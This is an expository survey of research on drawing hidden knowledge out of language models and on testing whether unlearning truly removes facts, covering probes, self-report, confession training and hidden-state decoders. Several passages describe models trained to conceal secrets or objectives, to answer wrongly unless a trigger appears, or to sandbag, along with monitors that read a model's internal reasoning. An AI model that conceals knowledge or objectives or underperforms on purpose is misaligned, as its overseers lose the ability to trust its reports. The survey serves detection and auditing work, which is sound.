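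The most effective techniques made the model continue a partly written text instead of answering the question in its usual role. With these, the auditor identified the hidden instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. In the word game, almost no technique worked when the prompts asked for the word directly, although combinations did better. Reading the models' internal states also helped, but less, perhaps because a model doesn't need to use the secret to refuse to answer.

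The auditor's task was easier because it knew in each case what kind of secret to look for. A developer taking an inventory may not know that a secret exists, and has far more than two possibilities to consider. Cywiński and colleagues also point out that each secret came from a single round of fine-tuning, whereas a commercial model learns to withhold information over several stages of training, which might make the habit harder to overcome. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that success with easily persuaded models is weak evidence about more capable ones, and have trained a model that withholds answers more persistently.

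### Models that withhold real facts

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies Chinese models that censor political subjects, instead of using artificial secrets. Qwen3 models often refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or give false answers, but they occasionally answer correctly. The researchers chose 90 questions that the larger of two Qwen3 models tended to answer badly, and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't censor these subjects.

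In ten replies to each question, the smaller model, with eight billion parameters, gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73%. The examples contained none of the censored facts, so the model must have had much of this knowledge already. The remaining 27% might be facts it had learned but still did not output or, because the list came from a different model, facts it had never learned.

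The result also shows that ordinary requests can miss much of what a model knows. A developer who stopped at the first ten replies would have found about a third of what the same model revealed after a little extra training. Simple changes to the prompt also drew more facts out of much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no technique eliminated false answers.

Casademunt and colleagues then asked the two Qwen3 models to judge their own replies. When the prompt presented a reply as another model's work, the Qwen3 models could classify it as true or false almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking them whether their last reply had been inaccurate worked less well. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, correctly labeled many false replies as inaccurate but also raised more false alarms. The smaller one labeled its replies inaccurate more often when they were truthful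 than when they were false. A tester might learn more by showing a model a claim and asking whether it is true than by asking whether the model has been honest.

### Training a model to confess

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two examples from each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In both, the model then had to state truthfully whether its answer was correct.

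The researchers next gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective, such as booking flights on only one airline, and told it to keep the objective secret. The original model always denied having one. The trained model achieved an F1 score of 0.98 for admitting when it had one, where 1 means no missed objectives and no false alarms. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

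This is good evidence that training can make a model more willing to disclose information, even on subjects far from the training examples. It is weaker evidence that such training would help a model list the facts it has stored, because the hidden objective was in the prompt throughout and the model did not have to recall it from its parameters. A model might be unable to recall someone's birthplace that it learned from one document among billions, however willing it was to disclose it.

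Confession training also changes the model being examined. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest behaviour in removable extra parameters that stay inactive during ordinary use. A developer could then question the model with the extra parameters active and apply unlearning to the original model.

### Using self-report before and after unlearning

Self-report is quick enough to use early in an inventory. CONFS takes about four minutes per author on one graphics processor and needs no training data or list of questions. It can bring up topics that no auditor thought of, although somebody still has to supply the person's name. The developer can then test each claim with direct and reversed questions, or check it against an outside source. The developer has no similar check for facts that the model leaves out. These may be the same obscure facts that it fails to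 recall under questioning, so asking for a list in a different way may not recover them.

After unlearning, a model's answer when asked whether it still knows the target facts may be unreliable. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models on new facts and compared the models' self-ratings before and after. Accuracy rose in all seven, by between 2 and 12 percentage points, but the self-ratings became less informative in six.

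Fu and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right has a higher rating than one it gets wrong. For a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the figure fell from 0.739 to 0.519, barely above the chance level of 0.5. Some models gave low ratings to questions they could now answer, while larger Qwen models tended to give high ratings to questions they couldn't. One possible reason is that the ratings depend mainly on later layers than the facts do, so training can change the facts without updating the ratings to match.

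These experiments added knowledge, and removing it might affect self-ratings differently. But the same mismatch could lead a model to deny a fact it still knows, which would look like successful unlearning. Fu and colleagues repaired the ratings in all seven models by training the models again after the update, using graded answers to show each one what it could now answer. A developer who did this after unlearning would need questions with known answers, which self-report was supposed to make unnecessary.

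## Reading knowledge from hidden states

Refusals, poor recall and faulty self-ratings affect a model's output. A probe avoids some of these problems by using the hidden states the model computes as it processes text.

To test whether a model knows where Oasis first played, a tester can show it the question with a candidate answer, such as the Boardwalk, and record the hidden state at one layer. This is a list of numbers **h**, usually several thousand long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the total into a probability that the answer is right:

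probability = σ(**w**·**h** + *b*)

Here **w** is the list of weights, *b* is the constant, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the hidden state were just (2, −1), the weights (1.5, 0.5) and the constant −1, the total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82.

Testers train the probe's weights on answers already labelled right or wrong and leave the model's own parameters unchanged. They usually train one probe per layer, pick the best with a small development set, and test it on questions from neither the training set nor the development set. The separate test questions are essential because a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few thousand training examples almost perfectly without learning anything general.

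### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe to measure latent knowledge, which they call hidden knowledge. Instead of judging the model by a single answer, they look at all the plausible ones and count how often a scoring method puts a right one above a wrong one:

*K*(*q*) = pairs with the right answer scored higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

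A tie counts as a failure. Averaging over every wording of the question gives *K*, the degree to which the model knows the fact. A stricter measure, *K*\*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order for every wording, and 0 otherwise.

The scores in this example are invented. Two of the five answers are right, since both name the Boardwalk.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probe's score |
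|---|---|---|---|
| The Haçienda | No | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| The Boardwalk | Yes | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| King Tut's | No | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| The Boardwalk club, Manchester | Yes | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Night & Day Café | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two right and three wrong answers make six pairs. Ranked by the probability of writing each answer, "The Boardwalk" outranks King Tut's and the Night & Day Café, and the longer name outranks only the Night & Day Café. The right answer ranks higher in three of the six pairs, which gives 0.5, the average for random scores. With the probe's scores, "The Boardwalk" outranks all three wrong answers and the longer name outranks two, which gives 5/6, or 0.83. *K*\* is 0 in both cases because the Haçienda outranks at least one form of the right answer.

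The two columns of scores illustrate a distinction on which the definition of hidden knowledge depends. An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried three: the probability of writing the answer, the same probability corrected for length, and P(True), the model's probability that a proposed answer is correct. An internal score can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if, for some internal score,

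average *K* (internal) > highest average *K* (any external score) + Δ

where Δ is a margin that rules out small chance differences. In practice the researchers used a significance test at the 5% level to set it.

The condition is met if a single internal score does better than every possible external score. Nobody can try every external score, so a better way of questioning the model might narrow any gap that the study found.

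### What three models ranked correctly but did not write

Gekhman and colleagues tested four kinds of fact from Wikidata: who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book. They chose these because each has many possible answers but only one is correct. They asked Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B about 1,700 questions, and collected each model's most likely answer and 1,000 random samples. For 64% of the questions, the exact reference answer never appeared, so they added it by hand.

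Another language model marked the answers. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 60 to 1, so a marker could be highly accurate overall and still accept many wrong answers. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts and estimated that, depending on the kind of fact, between 91% and 100% of the answers it accepted were right. They used only one wording of each question to save computing time, so the results don't show whether the rankings would change if the questions were reworded.

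They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, nearly all of which the model could probably answer. Each question came with the model's own right answer and a wrong one that it produced under more random sampling. They reasoned that if the training set included many questions the model could not answer, the probe might learn to detect whether the model knows an answer, which would not help it choose between two answers to the same question. They did not test whether this would happen.

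The probe beat the best external score for all 12 combinations of model and kind of fact, and its average *K* was 40% higher in relative terms. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, because P(True), the best external score every time, did especially well with Llama. A tester can therefore find some knowledge that a model rarely writes by asking the model whether a particular answer is right.

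One of the questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo's B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives some of Gemma's scores.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
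| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked it first and "Volvo" second. But the probe's scores were all below 0.5, so a yes-or-no test with that cutoff would have rejected all six answers. The probe succeeded only in ranking a list that already contained the right answer, and a tester without the reference answer could not easily tell this case from one in which every candidate is wrong.

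For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The probe still ranked the reference answer first on some of these, which made up 9% of all questions and are the extreme cases of hidden knowledge. The share was 7.2% when the researchers also required the model's probability of writing the reference answer to be below 1%. Calderon and colleagues would probably class most of these cases as recall failures, though they would have to identify them from the model's answers alone.

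Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose one answer to each question.

| | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's most likely answer is right | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Probe's choice among the samples is right | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Probe's choice is right once the list includes the reference answer | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |
| At least one sample is right | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

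Using the probe to choose among the model's own samples helped only a little, and the results fell well short of perfect selection, which would match the last row. Some of the correct samples may have been lucky guesses, which the probe would not be expected to rank above wrong answers. Even when the reference answer was on the list, the probe chose a wrong answer for about two-thirds of the questions.

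Gemma had the largest gap in average *K* but gained the least from the added reference answers. A large gap can come from many small improvements in ranking that never bring the right answer to the top. For an inventory, the number of facts the probe can single out is more useful than the average gap.

### Estimating how much a model knows about a name

Collecting and marking 1,000 answers per question is too expensive for a first look at a large domain. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, developed a much cheaper probe called KEEN. It estimates how much a model knows about a person or thing from the way the model processes the name:

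1. The program gives the model a short text, such as "This document describes Napoleon".
2. It records the hidden states at the last token of the name, from three neighbouring layers about three-quarters of the way through the model.
3. It rescales the numbers to lie between 0 and 1 and averages the three layers.
4. A linear probe turns the result into a score between 0 and 1, which predicts the share of common questions about Napoleon that the model would answer correctly.

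To train the probe, Gottesman and Geva first asked an average of 5.3 questions about each of 3,472 people and things. The probe's target for each name was the share of questions the model answered correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, answered 67% of its questions about George Washington correctly, so its target for him was 0.67. They trained the probe on 65% of the names and tested it on another 20%.

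Across six models, KEEN's predictions had correlations of 0.58 to 0.68 with the models' real accuracy, so they account for roughly a third to a half of the variation in accuracy between names. Views of a name's Wikipedia page correlated much more weakly with accuracy, at 0.25 to 0.32.

KEEN also did well on longer texts. A version trained to predict the share of accurate claims in biographies written by a model made predictions that correlated with the actual share at 0.77 for Pythia 12B and 0.66 for Vicuna 13B. For Vicuna, however, the logarithm of the subject's page views, with a threshold, reached 0.65, so the probe may have added little to what the researchers could have learned from the subjects' fame.

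When Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned LLaMA2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, KEEN's scores for those subjects rose, while its scores for other subjects tended to fall. This is encouraging, given that Fu and colleagues' models often rated their own knowledge less accurately after similar training.

A developer could run KEEN on every name in a directory, using one short text per name, and reserve the crawls and detailed questions for names with high scores. A high score for an obscure person would be especially useful, since nobody would otherwise think to check that person. But the score is a single number, so it can't show whether the model knows the person's job or their home address, and common questions are unlikely to cover the address.

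KEEN also has a weakness because its training targets come from the model's answers. If a model has encoded many facts about someone but can't recall them, KEEN is trained to predict a low score. Scores also fall as a model hedges on more questions about a subject. A model trained to avoid questions about private people could therefore get low scores for people it knows well, and a developer who used KEEN to rule out people the model doesn't know about would miss them.

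### What a successful probe may be reading

The main objection to all these results is that a probe is itself a trained model, so it might learn the task from its training examples instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. It might also pick up something that correlates with right answers, such as how famous a name is.

The basic defence against a probe learning facts from its training questions is to test it on new facts. A probe can't learn who one author married from a list of other people's spouses. Gekhman and colleagues removed any training question that also appeared in the test set. Because marriages work in both directions, they also made sure that nobody who was the subject of a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 questions barely improved the probe, which suggests that it wasn't mainly learning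 facts from those questions.

Test questions can share answers with the training questions. Some record labels represent thousands of musicians, so a probe could do better just by learning which labels are common. This can't explain the whole result, because the probe also beat the external scores on questions about spouses, where answers rarely repeat.

A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. For instance, a tester could give each record label a random verdict, so that Motown counts as right and Columbia as wrong whatever the question, and train the same kind of probe on these verdicts. The verdicts are unrelated to what the model knows about any musician, so a good score on new questions would show that the probe can succeed by memorising names. If this kind of probe scored much better on the real task, memorisation would be a less likely explanation for that score.

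Gekhman and colleagues report no control task, but they considered one likely correlate, the model's own probability of writing an answer. The correct answers in their training data were the model's first choices, and the wrong ones came from more random sampling, so a probe could have learned to prefer probable answers. Such a probe would fail on the 9% of questions with hidden answers, because an answer that never appears in 1,000 samples has a very low probability. When the researchers ranked answers by that probability, adding the reference answer never turned an imperfect ranking into a perfect one.

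The probe may also have learned to favour well-formed names, a shortcut that is harder to rule out. Every right answer in the training set matched the form of the name in the reference data, while the wrong answers came from highly random sampling, which can produce odd or badly formed names. The reference answers that the researchers added by hand were well formed too, so the probe could have ranked them high for their form. Researchers could check this by adding wrong names from the same database as the reference answers and seeing whether the probe ranks them just as high.

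A probe can also favor the right answer just because it is a reasonable guess. If a model knows that a politician is Japanese, a probe could read from the hidden states that a Japanese name is more likely for her husband than a French one. *K* would then be above 0.5 even though the model had never learned whom she married. Using the model's own samples as the wrong answers makes this less likely, since most of them will already be sensible guesses. Ranking the right name above all of them is stronger evidence, but it could still happen by luck on a question with only a few distinct wrong answers.

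These tests concern what information the hidden states contain. A tester can use a causal intervention to find out whether the model uses that information. Suppose a model accepts BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58. The tester changes the hidden state in the direction that the probe associates with wrong answers and lets the model continue. If the model then rejects BMW, but equally large changes in random directions have no effect, its later layers probably respond to the information that the probe reads.

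Gekhman and colleagues did not try this, and their definition of hidden knowledge doesn't require it. A fact can count as hidden knowledge even if the model never uses it to answer anything. This definition suits an inventory, because a developer would usually want to know about stored information whether or not the model currently uses it, but it is less suitable for describing what the model can do.

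A failed probe is much weaker evidence than a successful one. The information might be at another layer, or in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the probe might have had too few training examples on the subject. So a probe, like a set of questions, gives a lower bound on the model's knowledge, apart from some false positives.

### Turning hidden states into text

Linear probes return a number for something the tester chose in advance, while other tools produce words, which might reveal topics nobody thought to test.

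*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a hidden state and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

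The researchers measure the quality of a reconstruction by comparing its error with that of a very simple method:

score = 1 − (reconstruction error / error from always guessing the average hidden state)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. Initial training on summaries of text gave the two models scores of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised these to between 0.6 and 0.8. So the descriptions contain much but not all of the information in the hidden states. The main training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, or even readable.

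To test whether the descriptions reflect something the model uses, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made causal interventions. In one, Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the description of its hidden state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and had the reconstructor turn both versions into hidden states. They then shifted Opus's hidden state in the direction of the difference between the two. The couplet tended to end in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", although the intervention worked only about half the time.

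That edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after random changes to its hidden state, although the edit did not mention any particular answer.

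The descriptions are unreliable about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the tool on ordinary texts, where another model could check its claims about their content. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the tool named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Further training made the descriptions more informative on other tests but did not make false claims about the text less frequent.

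The tool is poorly suited to an inventory because a forget set consists of specific facts, and the tool is weakest with specifics. It is also hard to tell where a detail came from, because the verbaliser is a language model with knowledge of its own. If it wrote that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, it might have taken the venue from the hidden state or from its own knowledge. The detail would still be a useful lead, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under study, and the developer could check the detail with questions or a probe.

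Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The training needs examples with known answers, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that this restricts it to information researchers can already identify. In principle, a tester could ask an oracle whether a hidden state contains someone's birthplace, but the answer might be unreliable if the oracle was trained only on other kinds of information.

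The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, reads out single concepts from a model's middle layers. It uses calculations of how small changes in a hidden state affect the model's later computation, averaged over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens, which groups similar hidden states and largely discards the groups that give poor results. In their tests it was better than the J-lens at finding the intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. If a model were answering a question about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, such a lens might show "Paris" at a middle layer even if the word never appeared in the answer, but it would not show what else the model knows about Paris.

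Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that tools for putting a model's internal activity into words are proving workable, and that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on them. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools are of interest partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey's example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

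His judgement is about monitoring for unwanted behaviour, where a recurring theme in the descriptions can justify a closer look. The same tools are probably less dependable for an inventory, which needs correct names, dates and places.

### Finding the candidates to test

The probe in *Inside-Out* needs a question and a list of possible answers. For the capital of a country, a tester could try about 200 cities, but for a person's spouse, Gekhman and colleagues note, the candidates include about 8.2 billion people. They shortened the list by using answers sampled from the model itself, but for more than half of the questions, none of the samples was correct. For those questions, the probe could identify the right answer only because the researchers already had it.

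Once trained, KEEN doesn't need questions or answers, but the tester still has to supply the names. Tools that turn hidden states into text don't need a list of names, but they describe only what the model is processing. If the model is processing a text about Korean history, the description won't include what it knows about Oasis. The tester therefore has to choose texts that bring up the relevant subjects, and may miss any that the texts don't mention.

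A developer could collect candidate claims from a crawl or from the model's own account of what it knows, then use a probe to compare each claim with plausible alternatives. This might help remove one-off inventions. It would work less well on falsehoods the model learned from its training data, since the hidden states may represent them much as they represent true facts.

The method suits cases where a person asks a developer to remove her address. She can supply the real address, and the developer can test whether a probe ranks it above invented ones on the same street. If the model has also memorised her medical history and she doesn't mention it, the developer has no medical details to test with the probe.

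## Telling hidden knowledge from erased knowledge

If a model says that Oasis first played at the Haçienda, it may never have learned the real venue, or it may have been trained to withhold it. The answer alone doesn't show which. A developer needs to distinguish these cases after unlearning, because a model that only hides knowledge may reveal it later. Researchers have tried several ways to do this using hidden states or parameters, but their results disagree about how much knowledge unlearning removes.

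### The Probe of Internal Recognition

In a Concealed Information Test, an examiner shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger response to the true one. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, applies the same idea to hidden states. The method, called the Probe of Internal Recognition (PIR), uses multiple-choice questions and has four steps:

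1. A program gives the model a question with its options and records the hidden state **x** at the last token of each option.
2. For each question that the model can answer, the program subtracts the average hidden state of the wrong options from the hidden state of the right one.
3. It averages these differences over all such questions to get a recognition direction, **w**.
4. For a new question, it scores each option by the inner product **x**·**w**. The option with the highest score is the one the model is taken to recognise.

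Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and two known questions gave the differences (4, −1) and (2, 1). The recognition direction would be their average, (3, 0). If the hidden states for a new question were (4, 1) for the Boardwalk and (2, 5) for the Haçienda, their scores would be 12 and 6. PIR would therefore pick the Boardwalk, even if the model had answered "the Haçienda".

Ten known questions were enough to find a direction that picked out Gemma-2-9B's hidden answers 82% of the time. A direction learned from WMDP worked almost as well on MMLU as one learned from MMLU itself, so the direction seems to mark correct options in general rather than particular facts.

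To interpret the scores, Dingeto measured how PIR performs when a model lacks the answer. A question counts as known only if the model gets it right in every rotation of the option order. PIR's accuracy on the remaining questions, called the unknown-item baseline, ranged from 0.28 to 0.40. This is somewhat above the 0.25 expected from guessing, presumably because some of these questions are partly known and others have options that give the answer away.

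Dingeto told eight models from five families to give wrong answers to questions whose answers they knew. PIR identified the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. It reached 0.85 on a model trained to answer wrongly unless a trigger appeared in the prompt, and 0.93 and 0.90 on two models that other researchers had made to hide their abilities. Its accuracy was lowest, at 0.63, on a model trained to imitate a weaker one.

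The models also seem to use the information that PIR reads. When Dingeto added the recognition direction to the hidden states of a wrong option, Gemma-2-9B chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is clear but modest.

A tester who doesn't have the right answer can still compare the scores of the recognised option and the model's reply. A large difference suggests that the model is hiding something. In the Oasis example, the difference is 12 − 6 = 6. In three models trained to hide answers, this measure separated hidden answers from unknown ones with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89. The tester still has to supply the options. Dingeto also tried drawing them from a model's own sampled answers, but for a model trained to withhold answers, PIR was then right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a classifier that saw only the text of the candidates.

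### Recognition after unlearning

PIR gave very different results on unlearned models. The table shows its accuracy on WMDP questions about the material the models were supposed to lose.

| Model | Unlearning method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RMU | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NPO | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 0.91 | 0.51 |

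Recognition in Gemma and Qwen fell roughly to the unknown-item baseline of 0.35, the level for questions those models had never been able to answer. Zephyr's scores fell less. The Qwen and Zephyr models came from other researchers and had also lost knowledge outside the target subject, so part of their decline may reflect general damage.

Even the most selective run did some damage of this kind. After Dingeto used RMU to remove only cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma, recognition fell from 0.42 to 0.34 on that subject, but also from 0.91 to 0.68 on biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 on chemistry.

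Dingeto concludes that PIR can distinguish hiding from erasure, but defines erasure narrowly. Knowledge counts as erased if no prompt, password or trigger brings it back while the parameters stay fixed, and Dingeto accepts that further training can restore some of it. Testers may also be able to recover knowledge without changing the parameters. In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, some of the six unlearned Llama-3-8B models regained part of their lost WMDP score without retraining, although only 40–47% of the recovered answers sampled from two of them looked genuine.

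### A decoder that still finds the answers

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained a new output layer, or decoder, for each layer of an unlearned model, so that it could write answers directly from that layer's hidden states. The decoder learned from 80% of the forget set's questions and answers, and the researchers tested it on the other 20%. Training adjusted the decoder's weights *W* to minimise

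loss = −Σ log P_W(next answer token | hidden state)

and left the unlearned model unchanged.

One question was about the year in which, according to Elton John, Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for him and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005. After NPO the model answered 2004, and after a variant called SimNPO it answered 2000. For both models, a decoder applied to a layer near the end produced 2005.

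Across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the decoders recovered more from almost all the unlearned models than appeared in the models' own output. On MUSE's news articles, several unlearning methods had reduced verbatim copying almost to zero, yet the decoders still reproduced a good deal of the text.

A model can hold information that its output doesn't reveal. For example, suppose a hidden state has two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the output layer gives "2004" a score of *a* + *b* and "2005" a score of *b*. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is *a*. With *a* = 1, the model gives "2004" a probability of 73% whether *b* is 0 or 5. So *b* could record the true year without affecting these probabilities.

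Reisizadeh and colleagues prove a general version. Let *S* be the sensitive fact, *R* the hidden state, *Z* the next output token and *C* the text so far. Let μ be the average position of the hidden state along some direction for a given value of *S*, τ² the variance of random noise along it, and N(μ) a measure of how widely μ varies. Let ε be the most that a unit step in that direction changes the output scores, ignoring any change common to all of them. Then the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, satisfies

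I(*S*; *R*) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

I(*S*; *Z* | *C*) ≤ ε² · Var(μ)

If ε is zero, the output contains no information about the fact through this direction, however much the hidden state contains. The proof shows that such hiding is possible, but experiments are needed to test whether unlearning produces it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues report no results for an important control, a decoder trained on a reference model, which would show how well a decoder can do by guessing. TOFU's forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors, so if the researchers split it by question, the decoder saw about 16 answers about each author before the test. Knowing an author's genre and country makes many other answers easier to guess. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) argues for judging unlearning against a reference model, so that unlearning should change a model's hidden states in the way that retraining without the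 forget set would.

### Why the two methods can disagree

The two papers overlap most closely in their tests of Zephyr-7B, where both used WMDP's biology questions on versions of the model that had undergone RMU. PIR's accuracy roughly halved, while the decoder detected substantial leakage. The methods differ in several ways that could explain the different results.

| | PIR | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
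| What it reads | Which of the given options is right | The words of an answer |
| What it learns from | Questions the model can answer | Most of the forget set |
| What it is compared with | Questions the model can't answer | The unlearned model's own output |
| Likely error | Missing knowledge that now has a different form | Counting the decoder's own guesses as the model's knowledge |

PIR looks for a single direction that separates correct options from incorrect ones. RMU scrambles hidden states, so this separation could disappear while other traces of the fact survive. The decoder can adapt to those traces because it learns from many examples of them. It is also far larger than a probe. For LLaMA2-7B, an output layer has about 131 million weights, while PIR's direction has a few thousand.

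Some of the models in the decoder study may not count as erased by Dingeto's definition. On TOFU, Reisizadeh and colleagues also measured leakage in the models' ordinary output, using 64 sampled answers per question. The score was 84.3 before unlearning and 75.9 after NPO. These scores include lucky guesses, and RMU's was 96.7, higher than the original model's, so they overstate what the models know. Even so, they suggest that repeated sampling alone could still bring out much of the knowledge after unlearning.

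The older *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) also found knowledge with a trained reader. Its linear probes recovered the answers to easy Harry Potter questions from an unlearned model as accurately as from the original. To settle the disagreement, someone would have to apply both PIR and the decoder to the same unlearned model and to a reference model, using the same questions.

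### Activation fragmentation

PIR and the decoder test one answer at a time. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, instead look at many questions about one concept together. They change the identifying names in each question, so that a question about Harry Potter becomes one about somebody else, and subtract the hidden state of the changed version from that of the original:

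Δ**v** = **h**(original question) − average **h**(anonymised versions)

This removes most of what the two versions have in common, such as grammar. The researchers expect the differences to point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and to scatter if it doesn't. They call this scattering "activation fragmentation".

To measure it, they divide the questions into ten batches and find the average direction of each. Two of their scores compare every pair of batches through the cosine of the angle between them:

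distance score = 2 − 2 × average cosine

cosine score = 1 − average squared cosine

If all the directions coincide, both scores are 0. If every pair is at an angle of 60°, the cosine is 0.5 and the scores are 1 and 0.75. If every pair is at right angles, the scores are 2 and 1.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues compared 96 questions about Harry Potter with 100 about TOFU's invented authors. In all ten models they tested, the directions were more scattered for the invented authors, and the cosine scores differed by 0.686 on average. The researchers chose the layer that best separated the two sets of questions for each measure, but they report that a fixed layer at 80% of the model's depth also worked.

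The comparison may exaggerate what the method can detect. All the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, where the same names recur. The other 100 questions come from TOFU, which has 20 per author, so they must cover at least five unrelated people. The directions might scatter partly because the names vary, whether or not the model knows them. A more convincing comparison would use equal numbers of questions about one famous author and one invented author.

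The scores were worse at predicting whether unlearned knowledge could return. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues applied five unlearning methods to three models and tried four kinds of recovery test. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the two rankings match and −1 means they are opposite.

| Recovery test | Measure of scatter | Correlation with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Distance score | −0.51 |
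| Adversarial prompts | Spread of the raw hidden states | +0.45 |
| Changes to hidden states | Spread of the differences | +0.48 |
| Guessing whether a text was in the training data | All nine measures tried | None significant |

More scatter went with less recovery in the first test but more in the next two. Average recovery in the first test was close to zero for every method, so the scores there could reflect only small differences. For adversarial prompts, the sign of the correlation changed with the layer and the measure of scatter. One measure had a correlation of −0.83 at a late layer, based on only 11 runs.

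A developer therefore can't assume that a scattered concept has been safely removed. Low scatter after unlearning is more informative. For example, gradient ascent on LLaMA-3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to zero but left the geometry almost unchanged, which suggests that it mainly changed the output.

### Activation patching as a depth score

Another approach uses the original model to read the unlearned model's hidden states, which avoids training a separate reader. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) copies hidden states from an unlearned model into the original while the original processes the same text. If the original can still predict the answer, the copied states must contain the information it needs, or at least not prevent the prediction.

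Their Unlearning Depth Score takes two measurements at each layer, both of which record how much the log probability of the answer falls:

- *D*₁ is the fall after copying hidden states from a reference model.
- *D*₂ is the fall after copying them from the unlearned model.

If unlearning has removed the fact as completely as never learning it would, the two falls should be about equal. The erased fraction at a layer is *D*₂/*D*₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1. The score averages these fractions with *D*₁ as the weight, so that layers holding more of the knowledge count for more:

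depth score = Σ(*D*₁ × erased fraction) / Σ*D*₁

Layers where *D*₁ is 0.05 or less are left out. These are the figures for five layers of a model in one example, where the answer was "historical fiction" and unlearning had trained the model to reply that it didn't know.

| Layer | *D*₁ | *D*₂ | Erased fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.105 |
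| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.254 |

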